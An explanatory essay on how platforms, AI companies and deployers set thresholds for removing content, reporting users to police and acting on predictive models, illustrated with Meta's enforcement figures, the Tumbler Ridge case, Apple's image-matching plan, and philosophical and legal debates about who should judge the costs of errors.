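Removing a post instead of demoting it does 12 more units of harm if the post is harmless and 4 fewer if it breaks the rules. Removal therefore does less expected harm when the probability of a violation exceeds 12 / (12 + 4), or 75%.

Platforms should use much lower thresholds for posts that might be death threats. If a real violation does ten times as much harm at every step, the platform should label a post when the probability of a violation reaches about 2%, demote it at 9% and remove it at 23%. The harm figures are hard to choose because users' ratings of these mistakes can support quite different harm ratios.

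Bans and police reports apply to a person, so the platform can wait for evidence from several posts before it acts. It has good reason to wait, because it can restore a post within minutes but can't undo a police raid.

### How 0.1% becomes two million

Suppose users publish 2 billion posts a day, and one in 1,000 breaks the rules. The platform is considering two thresholds for automatic removal.

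| Per day | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| Correct removals | 1,800,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 1,998,000 | 199,800 |
| Harmful posts missed | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| PPV | 47% | 89% |

At the lower threshold, the software leaves up about 99.9% of harmless posts but still removes almost 2 million of them a day. These wrongful removals outnumber the correct ones because so few posts are threats.

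Each day, the higher threshold prevents about 1.8 million wrongful removals but misses 200,000 more harmful posts. It is the better choice unless missing a harmful post is more than nine times as bad as removing a harmless one. A platform might reasonably use the higher threshold for crude insults but not for threats.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimated in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* puts wrongful removals that quarter at more than 36.5 million items on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or about 570,000 a day across both.

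### Meta raises its thresholds

In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of items a day and estimated that one or two in every ten removals might be mistakes, not counting its action against large spam attacks. In January 2025 it announced that it would make fewer mistakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it then switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others, and in some cases required more than one review before a removal. It kept searching for illegal and very harmful content, but for milder violations it relied more on users to report a post first.

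Waiting for a report should make removals more accurate, because reported posts are more likely to break the rules. But this approach misses abuse in a private group whose members all enjoy it, since none of them will complain.

Meta publishes two measures that show some of the effects. *Precision*, or PPV, is the share of removals that were correct. *Prevalence* is the estimated share of views that went to content that breaks the rules. The table combines the figures above with later ones from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026, covering the end of 2025) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

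| Quarter | Mistakes | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 10–20% of removals (December) | 0.06–0.07% |
| Q1 2025 | US mistakes cut by half | About 0.09% |
| Q2 2025 | US mistakes cut by more than 75% | Increased |
| Q3 2025 | Precision over 90% on Facebook, over 87% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% |
| Q4 2025 | About the same, apart from a brief bug | 0.15–0.16% |
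| Q2 2026 | Precision about 91% on Facebook, 92% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% |

In each report, Meta accurately describes prevalence as largely unchanged since the previous one for most kinds of content, with a few exceptions, but the exceptions accumulate. Over 18 months, the measured prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook roughly tripled, from about one view in 1,500 to one in 490. Someone who looks at 500 posts a day would have gone from seeing such a post about every three days to about once a day.

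The higher thresholds explain only part of this. Meta attributes the rise in the second quarter of 2025 to changes it made to reduce mistakes, which is fairly direct evidence of a trade-off. It attributes the next rise largely to new training for the reviewers who label the samples, and the 2026 rise to real-world events. Meta also planned to start using AI to help measure prevalence in 2026, so the latest figures may not be comparable with earlier ones.

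The fall in mistakes is also less impressive if Meta achieved it by removing fewer posts. Suppose a platform removes 100 posts, 15 of them wrongly, then raises its threshold and removes 40, four of them wrongly. Its mistakes fall by 73%, but its correct removals also fall, from 85 to 36, and its precision rises only from 85% to 90%. Meta reported acting on less content in a range of policy areas in early 2025. Its 75% figure is for the United States and its precision figures are global, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the improvement came from removing less.

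A better model can reduce wrongful removals and missed threats at the same time. Meta credits large language models with cutting the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026. In an early test from Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, newer AI found more than twice as many posts soliciting sex as human reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

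### What the published error rates leave out

Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how the company estimates precision (positive predictive value) by having people relabel a sample of the items it acted on. This measure doesn't count missed threats, so a platform could get excellent precision by removing only the most blatant posts.

Estimating the misses takes a much larger sample. In the example above, the higher threshold leaves up 400,000 harmful posts among almost 2 billion, so a random sample of 100,000 would contain only about 20 of them. Prevalence comes closer to measuring misses, but it counts views instead of harm. A threat that only its target reads adds one view, while a gory video that 10,000 people scroll past adds 10,000.

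Both measures also depend on the rules, and Meta relaxed its rules in January 2025. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Lebanon, argues that treating stable prevalence as a sign that the changes did little harm is therefore misleading. If a platform stops prohibiting some kind of insult, those insults no longer count toward prevalence, even if users see more of them.

Averages also hide short failures, such as a bug at the end of 2025 that more than doubled Meta's false positives for what the company calls a very brief period. They count a wrongly removed holiday photo the same as a shop's advertisement wrongly removed in the week before Christmas, though losing the advertisement probably does more harm.

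The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish transparency reports that include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break these indicators down by language. Platforms must also report how many complaints they received about their decisions and how many decisions they reversed.

The Act doesn't specify how to calculate an error rate, and different methods can give very different results. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 100,000 of them wrongly. If 10,000 of the people affected complain and the platform restores 8,000 posts, it has reversed 0.8% of its removals, although 10% were wrong. A low reversal rate might mean that the software is accurate, or that people have given up complaining.

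### The account in Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the messages, and some urged managers to alert the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. OpenAI banned the account but didn't contact the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people, five of them students, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

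The software had flagged the right account, and the reviewers had agreed that it broke the rules, so a more sensitive classifier would not have changed that decision. The dispute is over the threshold for calling the police. OpenAI's detection did fail later, when its system for catching banned users missed a second account, which the company found after the police named the attacker.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister two weeks after the shooting. OpenAI had loosened its criteria some months earlier, so that staff could refer a user to the police even if the messages didn't mention a target, a means and a time. OpenAI would have referred this account under the new criteria. *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised to the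 town in April for not alerting the police.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out the current steps:

1. Automated systems flag a conversation or an account.
2. Trained staff read it in context. They can dismiss it, ban the user or pass it on.
3. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, the company investigates further and rates the risk using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
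4. If the risk to others seems imminent and credible, the company tells the police.

According to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, OpenAI announced two milder actions in October 2026. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and the company may pause an account after several such chats.

In September, British Columbia sued OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, arguing that "one telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's national police] could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). The lawsuit was the 38th case about the shooting in the same California court, according to Sharma (2026), *B.C. sues OpenAI*. The province relies partly on a 1976 ruling about a psychotherapist's duty to protect people whom a patient threatens. No court has yet applied that duty to an AI company or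 tested the province's account of who overruled whom.

### How many referrals would be worth it?

OpenAI has to set a threshold for everyone who writes similar messages, so the right decision is less obvious than it looks once we know how this case ended. Suppose 1,000 accounts a year look as worrying as this one, and one of the users will carry out an attack. Referring them all would lead to 999 police inquiries into people who would have hurt nobody. If the police were sure to stop the attacker, referring everyone would do less harm if the attack was more than 999 times as bad as a needless inquiry. Many people would say that a mass shooting is. If the police would stop only one such attacker in ten, the attack would have to be more than 9,990 times as bad.

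The actual number of similar accounts therefore matters a great deal. Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to review a year of flagged messages for any it should have referred, according to The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. That review could show how many more people the new threshold catches. OpenAI's records on the case might also show how staff applied the old threshold, but the company is fighting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to hand them over, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

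The calculation above includes only the harm to people whom OpenAI refers. Geist, in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, objects that a legal duty to report at a lower threshold would also encourage companies to watch everyone more closely. He expects the same standard would spread to emails, text messages and stored documents, because technology companies handle nearly everything people write. Geist accepts that, in hindsight, reporting this user would have been better. He wants the law to first require companies to publish their standards and the number of people they report each year.

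OpenAI disclosed that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). Its service has hundreds of millions of users, so that is roughly one referral per million users, or fewer. OpenAI didn't give a figure for any earlier quarter, so the effect of the looser criteria is unknown. It also didn't say how many referrals led to an arrest or turned out to be false alarms. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to including those figures.

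A case that OpenAI cites as a success shows how much harm a wrongful referral could do. A Brazilian farmer allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. Police held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If the threat was real, the referral may have saved a child's life. But the absence of an attack doesn't show whether the police prevented one or the man was never going to carry one out.

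Neither Canadian nor US law required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge user. Van Dort argues in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that companies should have to send serious threats to a tipline, where independent experts would decide which ones to pass to the police. The police could then receive fewer false alarms than if companies contacted them directly. The experts would still read the private messages of everyone the companies reported, so the proposal only partly answers Geist's objection. The EU already requires companies that host content to tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, but it doesn't require them to report how often they are wrong.

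### Thirty matches before anyone looks

Van Dort's model is the US system for reporting images of child sexual abuse. Companies must report such images once they know about them but don't have to search for them. The reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which forwards them to police forces around the world. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. Meta sent more than 2.6 million in the last quarter of 2025.

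Many companies find child abuse images by comparing a digital fingerprint of each picture with the fingerprints of known abuse images. In August 2021 Apple announced a version with two thresholds, one for the picture and one for the account. A customer's phone would check each photo before uploading it to Apple's storage service. Apple would be able to see the matching pictures only once an account had about 30 of them. An employee would then review them and, if they showed abuse, close the account and report it to NCMEC.

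The second threshold makes a large difference. Apple found three false matches in a test on 100 million ordinary photos, but to be cautious it assumed a higher rate of one in a million. Suppose 100 million innocent people each have 20,000 photos, and false matches occur independently.

| Matches needed to flag an account | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 2 million |
| 2 | About 20,000 |
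| 3 | About 130 |
| 30 | Practically none |

Apple required 30 matches before flagging an account, aiming for less than a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of wrongly flagging any given account. Three or four matches might be enough if false matches were independent, but someone who takes 15 nearly identical photos of a baby in the bath could get 15 false matches at once, so Apple left a wide margin. The drawback is that someone with 29 detected abuse images would go unreported.

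Critics objected mainly to the scanning itself. A government could order Apple to add other pictures to the list, such as political posters, and the phones would find those just as accurately. A higher threshold would not have met this objection, because critics feared harm from correct matches. Apple paused the plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022.

US law pushes companies towards a low threshold for reporting. Van Dort notes that the largest companies can be fined up to $850,000 for failing to make a required report, while a needless report costs them very little. Needless reports also take up police time. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 reports through NCMEC in 2024 and found that 99,375 of them, or 48%, did not involve a crime under German law.

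The software may have been wrong less than 48% of the time, because companies report what US law and their own rules prohibit, and some of that is legal in Germany. Each non-criminal report still gave the police somebody's private pictures or messages. The reports as a whole may well be worth this loss of privacy, since there was less than one non-criminal report for each criminal one. But to set its threshold, a company needs to know whether the least certain reports are worth sending, and the overall figure can't show that.

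The European Commission proposed a law in 2022 that would have let authorities order companies to scan private messages, including for new abuse images and for adults trying to groom children. Fingerprints can't find new images, so companies would need classifiers, which make far more mistakes. If a classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary photo in 1,000, an innocent person with 20,000 photos would have 20 flagged on average, and about 2% of such people would have 30 or more, so Apple's second threshold would no longer protect them.

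The European Parliament voted in 2023 to allow scanning orders only for people or groups already under suspicion, and to exempt end-to-end encrypted messages, which the company carrying them can't read. In November 2025 the member states' governments agreed on a version that dropped compulsory scanning and let companies continue to scan voluntarily. Neither body supported the general scanning orders that the Commission had proposed, but they still had to negotiate a final text.

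## Should models be scored together with decision policies, and by whom?

A platform that scans posts usually builds the classifier and decides what to do with its scores. In medicine, lending and policing, one company often builds a model and sells it to many deployers, who may use it in ways the company never sees. People disagree about whether the developer should have to judge the consequences. Philosophers of science have had a similar argument since the 1950s about whether scientists can do their job without judging how bad it would be to be wrong.

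### Ball bearings, vaccines and monkeys

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgments. No hypothesis is ever certain, so to accept or reject one they have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose tests leave a 0.1% chance that a batch of ball bearings for roller skates is faulty, and the same chance that a batch of polio vaccine contains active virus. If releasing faulty bearings is 10 times as bad as scrapping good ones, the factory should release them at any risk below about 9%. If the ratio for the vaccine is 100,000, the limit is about 0.001%, so the vaccine should not be released on the same evidence.

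Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" doesn't specify who will receive the vaccine. A risk that is too high for children might be acceptable for pet monkeys, so a single decision to accept or reject the hypothesis may be wrong for either the doctor or the vet. Always using the strictest standard would be wrong for every less demanding use. Jeffrey thought the scientist could either report a probability and let each user decide, or make a separate decision for each use. A developer who publishes calibrated scores without a threshold is taking the first option, while joint evaluation is closer to the second.

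Rudner had already objected that reporting a probability means accepting a hypothesis about what the probability is. Jeffrey denied that scientists need to accept those hypotheses either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious to his view. The objection also applies to classifiers. If 20 of 100 similar patients in the test data were ill, the developer will report a risk of 20%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 13% to 29%. A hospital with a 15% threshold is relying on the developer's judgement that 100 patients were enough.

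Such judgements can come even earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes Heather Douglas's study of research on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Experts disagreed about which tissue samples were cancerous, so researchers had to decide how cautious to be with the doubtful ones. Developers face the same choice when radiologists disagree about an image in the training data. If they count doubtful images as cancer, the model's scores will rise, and a hospital with a 5% threshold will call back more women. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, agrees that building a model in practice always involves value judgements, though he thinks some philosophers have inferred too quickly from the limits of data that algorithms contain them.

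Jeffrey's advice still holds in a weaker form despite these objections. A doctor and a vet can both use the same probability, even if it depends on debatable choices, as long as the scientist tells them what those choices were.

Recent work on *benchmarks*, the shared datasets and metrics that researchers use to rank models, takes up the same dispute. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat a benchmark score as a measurement and ask what else must be true to draw a conclusion from it. To infer that a model will do as well on new cases from the same population, a researcher needs a large enough random sample that the developer didn't use for training. Even a good measurement doesn't justify a hospital adopting a particular decision rule unless someone also shows that the rule reflects the benefits and harms, treats groups fairly and has no bad effects on the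 wider system.

### The case against joint evaluation

Developers can't foresee every use of a model, but they may not need to. Flores and colleagues choose a metric by asking only whether the deployer will decide about each person separately or fill a fixed number of places, and how precisely the threshold is known. If the developer knows only a plausible range, it can report results across that range. Guarantees that hold for every threshold at once can also help. A developer that declines to think about uses may still influence them through default settings, like the vendor in Scotland whose preset threshold would have meant calling back 48% of women.

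A more serious worry is that people disagree about harm and can choose the figures that make a product look better. The seller of model A could compare the two models' expected harm at m = 50, the seller of model B could compare them at m = 10, and each would find its own model less harmful. *agent-risk* (2026), which deals with changes to AI agents, recommends declaring the harms and the decision rule before anyone sees the results. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that the acceptable failure rate should come from public deliberation and not from the developer.

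*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, suggests publishing the harm figures with reasons, so that others can contest them. The figures should cover everyone a failure affects, not just the deployer's legal liability. For some severe harms, *RADE* sets a limit instead of a harm figure, so that a deployer can't justify them with large benefits elsewhere. The limits should hold within each affected group, because an average can hide a group that bears most of the risk.

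These precautions would reduce the problem but not remove it, since a developer can still lobby for a favourable range of thresholds. Leaving harm out of the evaluation doesn't avoid the problem either, because a developer who reports accuracy has chosen a harm ratio of 1 without having to defend it.

Results from one site may also be wrong for another. The Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool for US defendants, was built from 1.5 million cases in 300 jurisdictions. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) report in *Against Predictive Optimization* that violent reoffending is more than ten times rarer in some places that use the tool than in those cases. Scores there overstate the risk, so a court that keeps the usual threshold will jail too many people.

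This is a good reason to distrust a developer's estimate of total harm, but measures of the model alone also transfer poorly to new sites. Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its first sepsis model, but the outside evaluation in 2021 found 0.63. Liu and colleagues conclude that many deployers can't rely on the performance figures they get from vendors. Somebody has to measure results locally, whichever kind of figure the developer reports.

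If every developer used its own harm figures, researchers would lose the common benchmarks that let them compare models. The ranking of models on a benchmark can hold even when the data change. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, existing models did 11% to 14% worse on the new images but stayed in the same order, as Freiesleben and Zezulka recount. But changing the harm ratio can reverse the order of two models on the same data, as it does for A and B. Researchers could keep the shared dataset and report results at several agreed harm ratios, which would keep the models comparable and show where their order reverses.

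Joint evaluation could shift responsibility from the deployer to the developer. A hospital that sets a bad threshold might point out that the vendor approved it in its report. This shift can also happen without joint evaluation. Wang and colleagues note that government agencies often don't realise that buying a predictive tool hands some of their policy-making to its developer. The best protection is probably to record who chose the threshold and why, whoever does the calculations.

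### Should some decisions avoid prediction altogether?

Wang and colleagues object more radically to *predictive optimization*, the use of machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions about that person from the prediction, and describe seven problems with it. They reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight closely.

| Problem | Example |
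|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | Setting higher bail for risky defendants can make them more likely to reoffend |
| The model predicts a stand-in for what matters | A tool for finding patients with high medical needs predicts their costs instead |
| The training data don't match the people affected | A child welfare tool lacks data on families who pay for private services |
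| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A model with two facts per defendant nearly matches COMPAS, which had 137 |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | Unequal base rates lead to unequal false positive rates |
| People can't effectively challenge decisions | Defendants can't correct the information that COMPAS uses |
| People change their behaviour to suit the model | A proposed kidney transplant score gave patients a reason to neglect their kidneys |

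The researchers found at least partial evidence of every problem in all eight tools. They conclude that people should presume such systems illegitimate until the developer or deployer justifies them, so that critics no longer have to prove harm each time. But the evidence is uneven, and for a life insurance tool all seven findings rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, which the researchers attribute partly to secrecy and a lack of research.

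Measuring outcomes would reveal only some of these problems. Wang and colleagues imagine a US state that replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of each teenager's accident risk. The state expects 15% fewer accidents among teenagers and 10% more licences. But parents can no longer plan for when a child will be able to drive. Classmates bully the teenagers who are refused, and nobody can explain the refusals well enough for those teenagers to appeal. An evaluation that counted only accidents and licences would miss these harms, and an evaluator would have to think of them before adding them to the total.

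Defenders of prediction reply that without a model, a human or a crude rule has to decide, and these also make mistakes. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reviews a century of comparisons between statistical rules and expert judgement. In one analysis of 136 predictions, the statistical rule was better by at least about five percentage points in 46% of cases, the two were roughly equal in 48%, and the experts were clearly better in under 6%. Even very simple rules can work. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave Illinois prisoners one point for each of 21 favourable facts, such as having had a job. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime after release, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five points.

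Recht thinks this contest favors statistical rules from the start. If we score predictions by their average success, and the future resembles the past, the rule with the best past average almost has to win. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who made the case for statistical rules in 1954, gave the example of a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. A person can take the broken leg into account, but getting one unusual case right barely raises an average score. The evidence also comes from questions with a few possible answers, where the expert and the rule have the same facts. It is therefore a strong reply for a parole board choosing between release and prison, but a weak one for a social worker deciding how to help a family.

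It also isn't an argument for complicated models. Wang and colleagues point out that formulas people can work out by hand are often about as accurate as machine learning and easier to challenge.

Researchers separately dispute how well anyone can predict people's lives. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, teams submitted 160 models to predict how 15-year-olds and their families were doing, using surveys dating back to the children's births. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best models scored only 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. But Freiesleben and Zezulka mention another study that reached 0.53 for the hourly wages of people in their 40s, and they note that the challenge had data on only 4,242 families. Applying Rudner's argument to the challenge's result, they say that governments may give up useful policies if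 researchers wrongly conclude that lives are unpredictable, and may waste money and harm the people they meant to help if researchers wrongly conclude the opposite.

Wang and colleagues accept that the burden of proof should vary. They see little wrong with a travel agency predicting who might want a holiday, but they would demand much more proof from a court, because defendants can't choose another court and jail does serious harm. Their definition covers only predictions about the future, so it leaves out models that detect an existing cancer or match a face.

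Wang and colleagues suggest alternatives, including a partial lottery, which picks at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Suppose 300 applicants qualify for 100 college places. If 42 of the model's top 100 would do well, compared with 40 of a random 100, the college might reasonably prefer the lottery because it is easy to explain and hard to manipulate. If 70 of the model's top 100 would do well, the lottery would be much harder to defend. Wang and colleagues doubt that a lottery would be suitable for bail.

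*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) takes a middle position. It proposes questions for an organisation to discuss before it builds a tool, such as whether the predictive task is legitimate and whether the data suit it. Finding a problem at this stage costs an organisation much less than finding it after deployment, but someone must be able to stop the project if the answers are bad.

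### Two reports on one model

The developer and the deployer know different things, so they could each write part of the evaluation. The developer would publish the model's calibration and its error rates across thresholds and groups. The deployer would state its decision policy, local base rate and harm ratio, and later report the outcomes of its decisions.

Suppose a company tests a cancer screening model on 50,000 people, of whom 2% have the disease. Its report includes this table.

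| Threshold | Sensitivity, under 60 | Sensitivity, 60 and over | Sensitivity, everyone | False positive rate, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 94% | 90% | 20% |
| 5% | 60% | 81% | 75% | 7% |
| 10% | 40% | 61% | 55% | 2.5% |

The company also reports that, among people who scored between 5% and 10%, 9.2% of those under 60 and 8.0% of those aged 60 and over were ill. The scores are therefore about right in both groups, although the model misses a larger share of ill people in the younger group.

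A hospital plans to screen 10,000 people. Its records suggest that only 1% of them have the disease, and a panel of patients and doctors has set m at 30. If the company's error rates hold locally, the hospital can expect these results.

| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 1,980 | 2,280 |
| 5% | 25 | 693 | 1,443 |
| 10% | 45 | 248 | 1,598 |
| Flag nobody | 100 | 0 | 3,000 |

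The hospital chooses a threshold of 5% and publishes its reasons. If m is 30, it should act on risks of 3.2% or more. The disease is half as common at the hospital as in the company's data, so a score of 5% means a risk of only about 2.5%, and the ideal threshold on the company's scale would be about 6%. Anyone who disagrees about m can redo the calculation. Of the options in the table, 5% is best for any m between 23 and 85. A patient group that thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm would prefer 2%.

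The hospital then follows everyone for two years, using cancer records to find the cases it missed.

| | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 768 | 910 |
| Came for a follow-up test | 768 | 640 |
| Cases found | 75 | 56 |
| Needless tests | 693 | 584 |
| Cases missed | 25 | 44 |
| Harm | 1,443 | 1,904 |

The last row alone doesn't separate the model's errors from the effect of missed tests. The model flagged 76 of the 100 people who were ill, as the company had promised, but 20 of those 76 never came for the test. The false positive rate was 8.4% instead of 7%, which the company should investigate. If everyone had come, the harm would have been 1,554, so the hospital would gain more from sending reminders than from a new model. To find out whether the programme as a whole helps patients, the hospital would still need to compare them with people it didn't screen, ideally in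 a randomised trial.

Small deployers would struggle to write such a report. A clinic that screens 2,000 people might see 20 cases. If the model caught 16 of them, its true sensitivity there could be from about 58% to 92%. Clinics could pool their results, or a health service could measure the model's performance for them. An outside body should also be able to check both reports, since the company wants to sell its model and the hospital may not want to publicise its mistakes.

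### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act divides duties in a similar way for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in medicine, credit and policing. Developers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions, along with the metrics they used. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well the system works for particular groups. The Act doesn't require a particular metric or a harm ratio, so a developer could report AUC without reporting the harm done at any threshold.

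Deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. Public bodies, and lenders that use AI to score people's creditworthiness, must also assess the risks to people's rights before they start using the system. The assessment covers who might be harmed, how, and what the deployer will do about it. It is similar to the hospital's statement of its policy, but the deployer doesn't have to measure whether people end up better off.

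The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and the second to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

One part of the Act, in force since February 2025, partly matches the position of Wang and colleagues. It bans AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime, however accurate the systems are. Police can still use AI to support a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime.

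In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI mainly through its makers. Its rules for software that helps radiologists find and diagnose suspected cancers require evidence that radiologists do better with the software than without it. This tests the model and its user together, but the evidence can be measures such as sensitivity and specificity, which don't include a harm ratio. Since 2022 the law has also let the FDA authorise planned changes to a device in advance. The FDA doesn't regulate how doctors practise medicine, so it has limited control over what a hospital does with a model's score. The device rules also don't cover some software that advises doctors, provided the doctors can review the basis for its advice themselves.

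The US Federal Trade Commission came closer to judging a decision policy in its 2023 case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it had suspected of shoplifting or other wrongdoing. According to the commission, the software produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed customers, searched them, accused them in front of their families or called the police. In one case, they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

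The commission objected to how Rite Aid had used the software, and didn't set a maximum error rate for it. The company had not tested the software's accuracy before deployment, had used blurry photographs, had trained staff poorly and had not tracked false matches. Over five days, the system sent more than 900 alerts from over 130 shops for a single person's photograph, and anyone monitoring the alerts would have realised that most had to be wrong.

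Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed to a settlement that banned it from using facial recognition surveillance for five years. The settlement also required Rite Aid to regularly test any other automated biometric system it used to monitor customers, and to shut the system down if it couldn't control the risks to them.
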